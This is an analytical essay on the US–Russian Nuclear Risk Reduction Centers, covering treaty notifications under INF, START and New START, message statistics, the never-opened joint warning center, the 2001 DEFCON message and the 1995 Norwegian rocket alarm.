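Unscheduled messages fall outside the arrangement. They have no agreed form and no standing approval, so a senior official has to decide whether to send one. Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest a special format for crisis messages if the other official nuclear powers set up centers too. The system would flag such a message on arrival and trigger urgent calls within the receiving government. This would save time at the receiving end, but the sending government would still have to decide to use the format.

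### The joint center that never opened

The United States and Russia later tried to build the kind of shared office that the 1987 negotiators had rejected, a Joint Data Exchange Center meant to prevent false alarms. In 1995 the Russian military had briefly mistaken a Norwegian scientific rocket for an American missile, and Russia's warning satellites deteriorated in the years that followed. Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced the plan in September 1998.

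Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000) reports that the new center was modeled on a temporary one that American and Russian military officials had set up in Colorado Springs in 1999, to guard against an accidental launch when computer clocks rolled over to the year 2000. The permanent center was to cost $7 million and occupy a renovated schoolhouse by June 2001.

The *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (2000) set the rules. Its appendices, which appear in the White House's *The President's Trip to Europe* (2000), list the staff. The table compares this design with the 1987 design.

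| | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Joint Data Exchange Center (planned) |
|---|---|---|
| Location | One office in each capital | One compound in Moscow |
| Management | Each government runs its own office | Two heads, one from each country, with equal rights |
| Staff | Each government decides | 16 Americans and 81 Russians, including 50 Russian security staff |
| Information | Mainly notices about the sender's own activities | Launches that each side's warning systems detect, in near real time if possible |
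| Costs | Each side runs its own terminal; experts divide shared expenses | Equal shares for setting up and running the center |
| Duration | No end date | Ten years, with possible extensions |

Six crews, each with two Americans and two Russians, would have taken turns on duty. When either country's sensors detected a launch, the crew would have received the time, place, direction and general type of missile, but not which satellite or radar had detected it. The center would first have covered the two countries' own long-range missiles and most of their space launches, and later other countries' missiles. If Russian screens showed an attack that American sensors did not detect, the officers could have discussed the discrepancy in the same room.

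The memorandum left the governments to agree later on how taxes and customs duties would apply to the center and on who would be liable for any damage. Article 15 barred the Americans from starting construction until the liability agreements were in force, so a legal dispute could stop the whole project.

In 2001 Fox News reported that Russia wanted the United States to pay taxes on the equipment it brought in and to accept liability for the construction. Philip Jamison, a Pentagon official, said the delay "essentially boils down to diplomatic issues". American officials worried that agreeing to Russia's terms would set a precedent for their projects elsewhere. The new George W. Bush administration's review of its policy toward Russia had also slowed the work.

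In 2006 the two governments settled the same kinds of dispute over another, more contentious project, and American officials hoped to apply the solution to the center. In April 2007, however, two unnamed Russian officials told Arms Control Today (*U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle*) that the center's fate was tied to an American plan to put ten missile interceptors in Poland. They said that if the United States went ahead, Moscow would not want to risk revealing technical information about its warning systems. American officials were surprised and said they still supported the center.

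The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes the failure to disputes over liability and taxes alone. Those disputes explain the first years well, but not why the center still did not open after a possible solution appeared. The quarrel over missile defense is probably part of the reason. The Obama administration revived efforts to open the center, but the memorandum's first ten years ended in 2010 without one. Around the start of Joe Biden's presidency, *The European Missile Defense Factor in Russia–USA/NATO Relations* still argued for bringing the project back.

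The 1987 design avoided the tax and liability problem almost entirely. Each government worked in its own building with its own staff, and Moscow bought its American equipment, so neither side had to build or run an office under the other's laws. Russia would still have objected over missile defense even if two separate offices had exchanged the same radar and satellite data, because it was worried about what data it would reveal. The failure does not prove that joint staffing is impossible, because the two militaries had managed to set up the temporary center in Colorado Springs.

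Geoffrey Forden of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology raised a more basic objection to the joint center in 2001. He argued that Russian officers would not rely on American information when relations were tense, and that Washington should instead help Russia repair its own warning system. His objection is strongest in a case like Petrov's, where an American denial would have proved little. A launch notice requires less trust because Russian radar crews can check it against what they see.

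## The treaty notices: growth under INF and START, decline as the treaties ended

The centers opened in April 1988 but had very little to send at first, and Washington waited two months for its first notice from Moscow. A broader agreement on missile launches took effect when the two governments signed it on May 31, and the INF Treaty entered into force the next day. By the end of the year the centers had exchanged 1,800 treaty messages, almost all of them about the INF Treaty, according to the U.S. State Department.

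### The launch agreement of 1988

The State Department's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* describes gaps in the older rules on launch notices. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents covered only launches that would leave the sender's territory in the direction of the other country, so the Soviet Union did not have to give notice of a missile fired across its own territory. The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea covered launches into international waters, but it relied on governments' public warnings to pilots and ships, which can declare an area dangerous without giving the reason.

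In 1982 Reagan proposed notice of every launch of a long-range missile from land or from a submarine. Negotiators wrote the idea into the draft of START I, which was making slow progress. In May 1988 the Americans suggested signing the launch clause as a separate agreement. Shultz and Shevardnadze signed it at the Moscow summit that month, while START I took three more years. The agreement has no end date, does not depend on any other treaty, and has outlasted the INF Treaty, START I and New START.

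Besides setting the 24-hour deadline, the agreement protects the sender's secrets. For a submarine launch, the notice need only name a sea or bay, or one quarter of an ocean, so radar crews know roughly where to expect a missile without learning the submarine's position. The sender must give coordinates for the impact area but may make that area as large as it likes.

At the centers' tenth anniversary in 1998, Eric Newsom, the acting assistant secretary of state, said that their first message, on April 6, 1988, was a notice under the launch agreement, according to the USIS Washington File's *State Officials Celebrate 10th Anniversary of NRRC* (1998). But that agreement did not exist until nearly eight weeks later. The message was presumably a launch notice under the 1971 or 1972 agreement, since the centers had no other notices to send at the time.

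### What the INF Treaty added

The INF Treaty required the two countries to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers within three years, according to the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*. The *INF Treaty Text* designates the centers as the channel for data and for notices of destruction, movement and inspections. Each side first listed everything covered by the treaty that it possessed on November 1, 1987, then updated the list within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force and every six months after that.

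The notices between these updates let the other side follow weapons to their destruction. To destroy a regiment of SS-20 missiles, for example, the Soviet Union had to tell Washington at least 30 days before the work began how many missiles and launchers it would destroy, where they came from and where it would destroy them. Moscow also had to say in this notice where American inspectors would enter the country and when they would leave for the site. The missiles could be in transit for no more than 25 days. Within 48 hours of their arrival, Moscow had to report the times of departure and arrival, the means of transport, and a position for at least every fourth day of the journey. It had to send another notice within 48 hours of the destruction.

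That last notice had legal force. Under Article X, a missile counted as eliminated only after its owner had completed the agreed procedures and sent the notice.

Inspections created a rush of messages in the first summer. Each side could inspect every listed missile base, but only between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect. Each could then make 20 further inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five, for a maximum of 185.

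One kind of message had a much shorter deadline. For up to three years, either side could ask the other to open the garage roofs at a base for mobile long-range missiles and display the missiles in the open, so that satellites could count them. The host had to comply within six hours and keep the roofs open until 12 hours after it received the request. Each side could ask six times a year. An office that closed at night could easily have missed the deadline, so the 24-hour watch was useful even when there was no crisis.

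### START I and New START

START I covered far more weapons than the INF Treaty, including submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers, and had much longer rules on notices. The State Department's *START Treaty Notification Protocol* lists 19 kinds of notice about changes in data and 17 about movements. Others covered tests, conversions, new types of missile and requests to put weapons on display.

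Under START I, a country that lost a missile or another listed item in an accident had to report the loss within five days. It had to give the approximate or assumed location and date, and the circumstances "if such circumstances are known". The negotiators evidently accepted that the sender might not yet understand what had happened.

After START I took effect, the parties kept adjusting the rules through a joint commission on compliance and inspections, which met to settle practical problems. Several of its decisions are now part of the protocol. One let a government state that part of its data had not changed instead of resending the whole section every six months.

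New START, which replaced these arrangements in 2011, had a shorter list of notices. *New START ABA*, an American article-by-article analysis, describes eight kinds of notice about data and six about movements. Governments no longer had to announce in advance that a mobile launcher would move to another base. But they now had to include the identification numbers of individual missiles and bombers on the new forms, so each side could track individual weapons through the other's reports.

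The table compares the main deadlines in the three treaties.

| Event | INF Treaty | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full update of the shared data | Every six months | Every six months | Every six months |
| Start of a weapon's destruction | 30 days before | 30 days before | 30 days before |
| End of a weapon's destruction | Within 48 hours | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Movement of missiles | Within 48 hours of arrival | Within 48 hours of arrival; also 24 hours before a deployed mobile launcher relocates | 48 hours before a solid-fuel missile leaves the factory |
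| Missile launch | 10 days before, for launches that destroy a missile under the treaty | 24 hours before | 24 hours before |
| Major exercise with heavy bombers | Not covered | 48 hours before, and within 8 hours of the end | 14 days before (one exercise a year), and within 48 hours of the end |

The timing of a notice often depended on how the other side would check it. New START required notice before a solid-fuel missile left the factory so that satellites could watch it leave. John Holum, a senior arms control official, explained at the 1998 anniversary that a notice gave coordinates, a satellite photographed the place, and the treaty could require the owner to leave the dismantled weapon in the open so that it would be visible. If the photographs left doubts, inspectors visited the site, and another notice announced their visit in advance.

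Under New START, the inspecting side sent notice through the centers at least 32 hours before its team landed. The notice listed the team's members and their arrival airport but deliberately omitted the base they wanted to inspect. The team leader named the base in person, usually within four hours of landing, which left the host little time to move anything.

### One launch notice from start to finish

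While New START was in force, the officer in Washington would have used form 15 to give notice of the US Navy's planned Thursday submarine launch. It is one of 42 forms for the centers in the *New START Annex on Notifications*. The officer describes the impact area on the form either by its corners or as a circle with a center and a radius. The form also has fields for whether the Navy will fire one missile or more and, when the treaty requires them, for the radio frequencies of the test data.

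In 1998, Hal Kowalski, the American center's staff director, showed reporters how its equipment sent a message. The equipment encrypted the message and sent it along two routes, one over a land line to a satellite station at Etam, West Virginia, and the other to Fort Detrick, Maryland. Two satellites relayed the signals to ground stations at Vladimir and Dubna, and land lines carried them to the Russian center. If both satellite links failed, the operators could use a third.

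Kowalski said that a message usually took 30 to 45 seconds to reach Moscow, and that a reply normally came back within about two minutes. The computers were three years old and already outdated, but he saw no need for faster ones. Half a minute makes no difference to a notice due a day ahead. The slower work began after the notice arrived, when officers in Moscow translated it and passed it to the rest of their government.

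If bad weather delays the launch until Friday or Saturday, the Navy does not need to send another notice, because a launch notice is valid for four days, counting from the planned date. The agreement does not require notice of a cancellation either. This spares both centers some work, but a Russian radar crew may spend days expecting a missile that never comes. After four days, the crew knows that a later launch would need a new notice.

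A successful test of a missile counted under New START would also change the American inventory, and the United States would have five days to report the change. The officer would report it on a different form, citing the launch notice in the reference field. If the Russians found either message unclear, they could ask for an explanation on form 41, and Washington would answer on form 42. Form 43 was for any message about the treaty that fitted none of the standard forms.

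Other events produced even more messages. To destroy a missile silo, a government had to include it in an annual plan, give 30 days' notice of the work, report the start, and then report the end. It could combine several silos in one message, but it still had to give all the dates for each silo. Because of requirements like these, two countries that were reducing their arsenals could keep sending each other thousands of notices.

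### From one link to a network

By the mid-1990s the two governments had expanded the centers' work to cover START I, advance notice of major bomber exercises, and two treaties on underground nuclear explosions, according to the U.S. State Department. After the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also had duties under START I and the INF Treaty, so the American center set up a link with each.

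The wider expansion began in November 1991, when the American center joined a communications network for the countries of what is now the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The center used the network to exchange notices under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty), which limited tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and similar weapons. The network also carried notices under the Vienna Document, a set of confidence-building measures in which European and North American states report on their forces and exercises.

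Other agreements followed:

- **Open Skies Treaty.** The center handled data about test flights from 1996, six years before the treaty on unarmed observation flights took effect.
- **Chemical Weapons Convention.** From 1997 the center exchanged notices under this global ban, its first work for an agreement that reached beyond Europe.
- **Hague Code of Conduct.** Under this voluntary code on missiles, the center announces American missile and space launches. Its first notice, on May 13, 2010, covered the next day's launch of the space shuttle *Atlantis*.
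- **Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency.** The center received its first notices in November 2010, announcing an inspection in the United States.

The two countries added notices about computer incidents in 2013.

The center's statements about its reach vary. In 1998 officials spoke of more than 100 countries, including those linked indirectly, for example through an international organization. The later figures of 50 to 55 partners refer to governments that exchange information with the center. By 1998 the center ran seven communications systems. Kowalski recalled that ten years earlier it had three computers for messages to and from Moscow, in a space of about 16 by 16 in the State Department's operations center.

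Most of this growth took place in the American office, not on the link between Washington and Moscow. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Vienna Document added to the staff's work, but many of the messages came from other countries over other networks. The largest message totals therefore include messages from countries that had no part in the 1987 agreement.

### What the message counts measure

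The best-known figure from the tenth anniversary, 15,000 notifications, is the count for 1997 alone, according to both Newsom's speech and Porth (1998), a reporter for the US government's information agency. Gottemoeller and Zhukov quote it without a year, so a reader could mistake it for the total of the first decade. Strobe Talbott, the acting secretary of state, expected about the same number in 1998.

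In his reply to Talbott's greeting that same day, General V. Romanov wrote that the Russian center had sent the United States more than 7,900 notifications since 1988 and received more than 9,850. That makes about 17,750 in ten years, or nearly 1,800 a year, almost exactly the number for 1988. The American office's total traffic, however, was about eight times as high in 1997 as in 1988. Even if traffic with Moscow in 1997 was twice the ten-year average, about three-quarters of that year's 15,000 messages involved other partners.

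New START produced notices at a similar rate. The centers had exchanged over 1,800 under it by the end of 2011, its first year, and over 25,000 by early 2023, an average of about 2,100 a year.

Jody Daniel, the American center's director, gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov a more detailed breakdown for 2017 to 2022. The table shows incoming messages before the slash and outgoing ones after it. The table and its totals leave out a small number of notices about computer incidents.

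| Agreement | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START | 1,035 / 1,172 | 941 / 1,479 | 854 / 1,514 | 825 / 1,295 | 677 / 1,027 | 891 / 1,182 |
| Vienna Document | 1,608 / 35 | 1,744 / 40 | 1,885 / 33 | 1,100 / 24 | 1,253 / 23 | 1,561 / 36 |
| CFE Treaty | 1,136 / 55 | 1,110 / 48 | 974 / 50 | 909 / 48 | 891 / 34 | 844 / 55 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 921 / 80 | 582 / 65 | 915 / 89 | 533 / 45 | – | – |
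| Chemical Weapons Convention | 56 / 76 | 53 / 78 | 70 / 101 | 59 / 59 | 47 / 66 | 77 / 122 |
| Hague Code of Conduct | 0 / 46 | 0 / 48 | 13 / 31 | 61 / 70 | 69 / 63 | 66 / 114 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 7 / 7 | 7 / 7 | 7 / 7 | 7 / 7 | 7 / 7 | 7 / 7 |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| INF Treaty | 8 / 4 | 4 / 2 | 2 / 0 | – | – | – |
| Service and miscellaneous | 4 / 6 | 19 / 8 | 6 / 7 | 10 / 2 | 0 / 2 | 10 / 2 |
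| **Total, in and out** | **6,258** | **6,237** | **6,560** | **5,056** | **4,168** | **4,976** |

In 2022 the American center received 891 notices under New START and sent 1,182, for a total of 2,073, or about 5.7 a day. (Gottemoeller and Zhukov's text gives the same numbers for "2022–23", so the period may not be exactly a calendar year.) The rate is close to the average over the treaty's first 12 years. Russia sent almost a third more notices in 2022, when it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, than in 2021.

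In every year in the table, the United States sent more New START notices than it received. Each side reported on its own forces, so a country that moved its bombers or changed its missiles more often had more to report. The gap therefore does not show that Russia was hiding anything.

New START also accounted for 78 percent of the messages the center sent in 2022, but only 26 percent of those it received. The European agreements made up a larger share of the messages received than of those sent, because many governments sent reports to Washington while the United States reported only on its own forces.

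The notices sent under the nuclear test treaties were the most routine. Each side sent exactly seven a year under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits the size of underground nuclear tests. The Soviet Union last tested a nuclear weapon in 1990 and the United States in 1992, so these notices presumably report that neither country plans a test.

Total traffic in 2017 was already far below the 15,000 of 1997, but the exchange with Russia had not shrunk. New START alone produced 2,207 notices in 2017, more than the yearly average for the centers' first decade. Nearly all of the fall was therefore in messages to and from other countries, which had dropped by about two-thirds. This makes the overall totals a misleading measure of how closely the United States and Russia were cooperating. The published figures do not show which agreements lost the most traffic, and none of these numbers alone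 shows whether the notices made war less likely.

### How the treaty traffic ended

INF notices had dwindled long before the treaty ended, so its collapse reduced the centers' traffic only slightly. The two sides destroyed about 2,700 missiles, and inspections stopped in 2001, after the 13 years the treaty allowed for them. By 2017 the American center handled only 12 INF notices a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) reports that Washington and Moscow both suspended the treaty on February 2, 2019, after the United States accused Russia of violating it, and that it lapsed on August 2.

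Open Skies, by contrast, was still busy, with the American center handling 1,004 notices under it in 2019. The United States left the treaty in November 2020, and Russia followed in December 2021. The American exit accounts for about two-fifths of the fall in the center's total traffic between 2019 and 2021. Notices under New START and the Vienna Document also fell in those years, probably in part because the pandemic kept inspectors and troops at home. But New START notices recovered in 2022 while inspections were still suspended, so the missing inspections cannot explain much of the earlier drop in those notices.

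New START's breakdown began with the pause in inspections. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the two sides agreed to the pause in March 2020. In August 2022 the United States gave notice that it intended to resume inspections. Russia responded by suspending inspections on its territory, saying that Western airspace restrictions kept its own inspectors from traveling. The exchange of notices worked as designed, but it could not force Russia to allow inspections.

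In January 2023 the State Department reported that it could not certify Russia's compliance with New START. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* quotes the Russian Foreign Ministry's reply, which ruled out concessions until Washington "reviews its hostile policy towards Russia". Moscow announced in February that it was suspending the treaty. It later made any return conditional on the United States ending its support for Ukraine's defense.

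Russia stopped sending New START notices on February 28, 2023. The United States continued for three months, hoping to persuade Russia to resume. If it kept up its 2022 pace, it sent about 300 notices in that time. From June 1 it too withheld the daily reports on the location and status of its weapons, a step it described as reversible, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*.

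The State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) found that at the end of 2024 Russia was still failing to provide the notices and data updates that the treaty required. The American government considered Russia's suspension of the treaty legally invalid, so it counted each missing notice as a violation. New START expired on February 5, 2026, leaving no treaty limits on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972.

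The CFE Treaty also fell apart during this period. Russia withdrew in November 2023, and the United States then suspended its own participation.

### What the link carries now

Launch notices continued after the breakdown. The Russian Foreign Ministry said that Russia would keep sending them after suspending New START, as Maloney notes, and the United States said in June 2023 that it was still sending its own. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation*, published in May 2026, three months after the treaty expired, reports that notification between the two countries has continued "to this day".

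Part of the reason is legal. New START required launch notices "in accordance with" the 1988 agreement, so the duty under that agreement remained when the treaty ended. If the Americans had left the launch clause in the START draft in 1988, the two governments would have needed a new agreement to keep it, at a time when they were barely negotiating.

The State Department (2023) wrote that most New START notices helped each side verify the other's compliance. A report that a bomber has moved mainly benefits the country receiving it, so a government can withhold such reports to apply pressure. A launch notice also protects the sender, because without it a foreign radar crew could mistake a test for an attack. Either government could stop sending launch notices as a protest, but it would put itself at risk.

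In June 2023 the United States was still notifying Russia of major bomber exercises under a separate 1989 agreement. Public sources do not show whether Russia was doing the same, or whether either country still does. The two nuclear test treaties remain in force, so the 16 notices a year under them have probably continued. The operators were still sending service messages and testing the line in 2023, and the right to send an unscheduled message does not expire.

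Nobody has published message counts for the years after 2022, and the confidentiality rule in the 1987 agreement makes it hard for outsiders to reconstruct them. Without New START, the nuclear test notices, service messages, launches and exercises probably add up to a few dozen messages a year, perhaps somewhat more. The centers also test the line every two hours, or about 4,400 times a year, so nearly all the traffic between them now consists of these tests.

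More countries may start giving launch notices. According to Kurs' *USA and 40 other states urge advance warning of intercontinental missile launches*, a Ukrainian news report, the United States and 40 other countries have called on all states to announce long-range missile and space launches at least 24 hours ahead. The proposal resembles the 1988 agreement but adds the general class of missile, the time window and the direction of flight.

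The surviving traffic also shows that the two governments send little when no agreement requires it, even with the channel open. Between 2017 and 2022, the American center recorded about 33,000 messages, of which only 76 were in the "service and miscellaneous" category, where messages outside any treaty would appear.

The treaty notices also gave staff regular practice. Under New START, officers at both ends handled notices several times a day, with fixed deadlines, a way to query unclear messages and a commission to fix rules that did not work. The two-hourly tests do not give translators practice with Russian forms or show whether the Pentagon passes on what it receives. The American staff still get such practice from other agreements, though very little of it now involves Moscow. At 2022 rates, those agreements would bring in about 2,000 messages a year, even without the CFE Treaty.

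## Unscheduled messages and the evidence that the centers reduce risk

With New START gone, the case for keeping the Washington–Moscow link open rests partly on what the centers could do in an emergency. The U.S. State Department calls the centers' unscheduled messages "goodwill messages". Gottemoeller and Zhukov acknowledge that staff rarely send them. The best-documented example is from September 11, 2001.

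### The message of September 11, 2001

That morning, hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon. The United States moved its forces to DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels of military readiness. Another nuclear power can mistake such an alert for preparation for an attack, so American officials wanted to explain it to Moscow.

The military's own link to Russia ran through the Pentagon and was down, so Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, had the center send a message to its Russian counterpart. The message reported the move to DEFCON 3 and added, "This is not directed at Russia, this is due to current emergency situations." A framed printout now hangs in the American center, and officials there told Time magazine that the message was the clearest illustration of their task.

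The center could step in because it was in a different building and department from the military link. Officers were already on duty at both ends, so Armitage did not have to find out whom to call in Moscow. He still had to decide whether to send the message and what it would say, because no agreement specified either.

It is harder to tell how much the message mattered. Some accounts make the situation sound more extreme than it was. American forces went to DEFCON 3, two steps below the highest alert level, but the State Department's history of the center says they went to the highest. Time describes the center as the only line to Moscow still working, but Gottemoeller and Zhukov note that President Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President George W. Bush. The two governments therefore had at least one other way to talk, though perhaps not as early.

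Neither the State Department nor Gottemoeller and Zhukov report how long the message took to reach Russian commanders or whether it changed what they did. The message probably spared them some guesswork. The Russians also had good reason to believe it, because the attacks were on television around the world. The same two sentences would have been much less convincing in a confrontation between the United States and Russia.

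### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this success with an alarm six years earlier, when nobody used the centers. On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told other governments about the flight. Kolbjørn Adolfsen, one of the Norwegian scientists, said that a message had gone out through the foreign ministry on December 14, six weeks before the launch (McKevitt 2026, *'Somebody perhaps decided to test us'*). The notice reached the Russian Foreign Ministry but never got to the crews of the early-warning radars, and nobody has established why.

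The crews saw a rocket that flew much like a Trident, a missile that American submarines carry. It climbed to 908 miles, and Adolfsen suggested that the Russians reacted because no earlier northern-lights rocket had flown so high. Even a single missile could be alarming, because the Russian military had studied the possibility that one warhead, exploding at high altitude, could blind its radars just before a larger attack.

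Russian computers classified the rocket as a combat missile and raised the alarm. Within minutes, officers worked out that it was not heading for Russia, and it fell into the sea near the Arctic island of Spitsbergen, as planned. A day later, President Boris Yeltsin told a Russian news agency that he had turned to his "nuclear briefcase" for the first time. The briefcase links the president to his commanders and lets him authorize a nuclear strike. Five days after the launch, Russia attributed the alarm to "a misunderstanding", and a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that Norway had followed the normal procedure.

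### How close Russia came to a launch

Accounts of the danger differ enormously. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997), in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, used it to argue that the United States and Russia should stop keeping missiles constantly ready to fire. They describe the article's minute-by-minute "timeline for a catastrophe" as an extrapolation from the real events, so it illustrates what might have happened.

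Several Russian specialists think the danger was small. Vladimir Dvorkin, who headed a research institute in the Russian Defense Ministry, said he saw no danger, "none at all", because no leader would order a nuclear strike over one missile. Pavel Podvig, a leading researcher on Russian nuclear forces, rated the incident three out of ten in an interview for Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020). He thought it highly unlikely that the alarm reached Yeltsin on the day of the launch, and plausible that officials staged the scene with the briefcase a day later.

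Podvig also explained that Russia's standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on its own territory before launching. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a serious international crisis comes first in nearly any scenario for using these weapons. Russia and the United States were not in such a crisis in January 1995.

Yeltsin's story is weak evidence because he had reasons to embellish it. His army was doing badly in Chechnya, and the Russian newspaper Kommersant wrote two days after the launch that the rocket had given him a chance to remind the world of his half-forgotten briefcase. The early-warning troops also stood to gain from a dramatic story. According to the newspaper Izvestia, the incident helped them show their importance when the missile forces wanted to take them over. But Dvorkin worked for the ministry whose system had raised the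 alarm, so he had an interest in playing it down.

Two other accounts fall between these extremes. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote in 1997 that the alarm had reached the briefcase but reportedly not the launch crews at missile bases. According to the Nuclear Museum, James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress in 1996 that the rocket had caused "some sort of alert, not a full strategic alert".

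Russia had still not officially disclosed the details ten years later, as Podvig noted in *Reducing the risk of accidental launch* (2005). The milder accounts seem more likely, since the alarm was brief and there is little sign that it reached anyone who could fire a missile. Gottemoeller and Zhukov give a more alarming account, in which Yeltsin put his strategic forces on high alert. If Podvig is right, a better notice would have prevented a few minutes of alarm at a command post, which would have been worthwhile but much less important than preventing a nuclear war.

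### Whether a center would have prevented the alarm

The notice went missing somewhere between the Foreign Ministry and the military. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it "fair to assume" that it would have reached the right people if Norway and Russia had routed it through the Russian center. That center is inside the Defense Ministry, and its staff routinely pass on news of missile launches, so sending the notice there would probably have helped.

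But the centers had been open for almost seven years by then, and the US–Soviet launch agreement did not cover this flight. The agreement applies to the two countries' strategic missiles, not to research rockets, and Norway is not a party to it. Because Americans were on the scientific team, Washington could have sent Moscow an unscheduled message, but only if somebody had realized beforehand that a flight to study the northern lights might look like an attack. With a broader rule on which launches need a notice, nobody would have had to foresee this.

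The notice may also have been part of the problem. According to a Russian newspaper account that Russia Matters quotes, it gave the place of the launch but not the time, which depended on the weather. An American launch notice to Russia, by contrast, gives a date and expires after four days. Even if the Norwegian notice had reached the radar crews, they would have had a six-week-old message with no launch time.

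The link was fast enough for Russian officers to have asked Washington about the rocket while it was in flight, but the American watch officer might not have known the answer. That afternoon, when a Russian news agency wrongly reported that Russia had shot down a missile, a Pentagon spokesperson had only "reports of reports", according to McKevitt.

In January 1999, Norway again notified Russia before firing a research rocket. Russian sensors detected it, and a spokesman for the missile forces announced matter-of-factly that it posed no threat, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Norway had still not joined the 1987 agreement. The Russian government may have handled the notice better, or the crews may have remembered 1995. Either way, the second launch suggests that Russia could avoid another alarm without Norway joining the agreement.

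### Predictability, reliability and timeliness

Gottemoeller and Zhukov concede that there is little public evidence that the centers have prevented an accidental nuclear war. They cite a 2023 report by the National Academies of Sciences, which explains that nuclear risk is hard to measure because countries have almost never used nuclear weapons and because the danger depends on what leaders perceive and intend. RAND, an American research institute, found that the United States does not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. Without such a method, nobody can calculate how much of that risk the centers remove.

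Gottemoeller and Zhukov therefore propose judging the centers by three qualities that are easier to observe:

- **Predictability.** The two governments exchange an agreed amount of information, in agreed formats, as a matter of routine.
- **Reliability.** Somebody always picks up a message and passes it to the right agencies, and the receiving government can be confident that the message is genuine.
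- **Timeliness.** Messages arrive almost immediately, and staff process them quickly.

The argument is that accidental escalation begins with a misreading, and that governments are less likely to misread each other when they regularly receive prompt information from a source they know. Gottemoeller and Zhukov add that routine explanations help a government distinguish the other side's deliberate threats from activities not meant as threats.

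This is a fair way to judge an office that controls its messages but not presidents' decisions. A fire department can be judged by how fast its engines arrive, even though response times do not predict the number of fires. But very little of the published data measures these three qualities.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that the message counts "convey a sense" of the exchange's reliability and timeliness. The counts show that the centers were busy and exchanged messages regularly. But the 891 New START notices that Russia sent in 2022 do not show how many it should have sent or how many arrived late. To measure reliability, researchers would have to compare the notices with events that satellites or inspectors had observed. To measure timeliness, they would have to compare the time of each notice with its deadline.

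The Norwegian case shows another gap, because a measure that stopped at the receiving office would count it as a success. Norway sent its notice six weeks ahead, and it reached the Russian government but not the radar operators. Timing the translation and distribution of messages, as Gottemoeller and Zhukov propose, would catch some failures of this kind if the timing continued until the notice reached the radar operators.

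They also accept that the assumption behind the centers, that openness makes both sides safer, is "not axiomatic". A government that learns more about its rival's forces may become calmer or may find a weakness to exploit. The launch notices mostly avoid this problem because they reveal little beyond the date and area of a test.

### The absence of war and the threats since 2022

The United States and Russia have not fought a nuclear war since the centers opened in 1988, but they had also avoided one for almost four decades before that, from the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. Fear of retaliation, cautious leaders and luck could all explain the long peace. The centers' effect is also hard to isolate because the two governments created them while relations were improving, and that improvement could have produced both the centers and the calmer years that followed.

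The centers are also of little use when a government wants to frighten its rival. At the start of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Putin announced a "special duty regime" for Russia's nuclear forces, and Russian leaders later made veiled nuclear threats. The link worked throughout but, as Gottemoeller and Zhukov acknowledge, it gave Washington no way to handle these threats.

They argue that the notices still helped by clearing up possible misreadings of how each side was moving its strategic forces. This is plausible, and such help would have been especially valuable during a war, but they do not identify a misreading that a notice corrected.

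After Putin's announcement, Washington postponed a test of a long-range missile, even though Moscow would have received the usual launch notice. The postponement also suggests that American officials saw limits to what a notice could do while tensions were so high.

Both governments have nevertheless kept their centers staffed since Russia suspended New START. A State Department official told Time that Moscow seemed to share the American view of the line's "great value". The decision to keep paying for the centers is some evidence that they are useful, but not strong evidence that they prevent wars, because the line costs little compared with the weapons it concerns, so a small benefit would justify it. Gottemoeller told Time that the United States does not depend on notifications alone to follow Russia's nuclear forces, although it had "lost something" when they stopped.

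### Evidence from other crisis lines

The wider record of hotlines does not settle the question either. Governments have released only part of it, and no one can rerun a crisis without the hotline. Even where the messages are public, scholars disagree about their effect. Desmond Ball, an Australian defense scholar, suggested in 1991 that the hotline exchange of June 10, 1967, may have prevented a superpower clash during the Arab–Israeli war, but Miller thinks it made the crisis worse.

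An exchange that day shows that speed is not enough. President Johnson had told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that Israel was ceasing military action in Syria. Kosygin replied over the hotline that events did not confirm this. Johnson's assurance had arrived quickly, but it concerned the actions of a third country that he did not control. Treaty notices mostly avoid this problem because each government reports on its own forces.

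Other cases are just as hard to use as evidence. The Soviet Union reportedly used the hotline in December 1984 to warn Washington about a stray missile, but the story appears to rest on a report in a British tabloid. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan. The two countries reportedly did not use their hotline, and no war followed. President Jimmy Carter said that after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, he used the Moscow line to send the toughest message of his presidency. Beijing has sometimes not answered American calls during a crisis.

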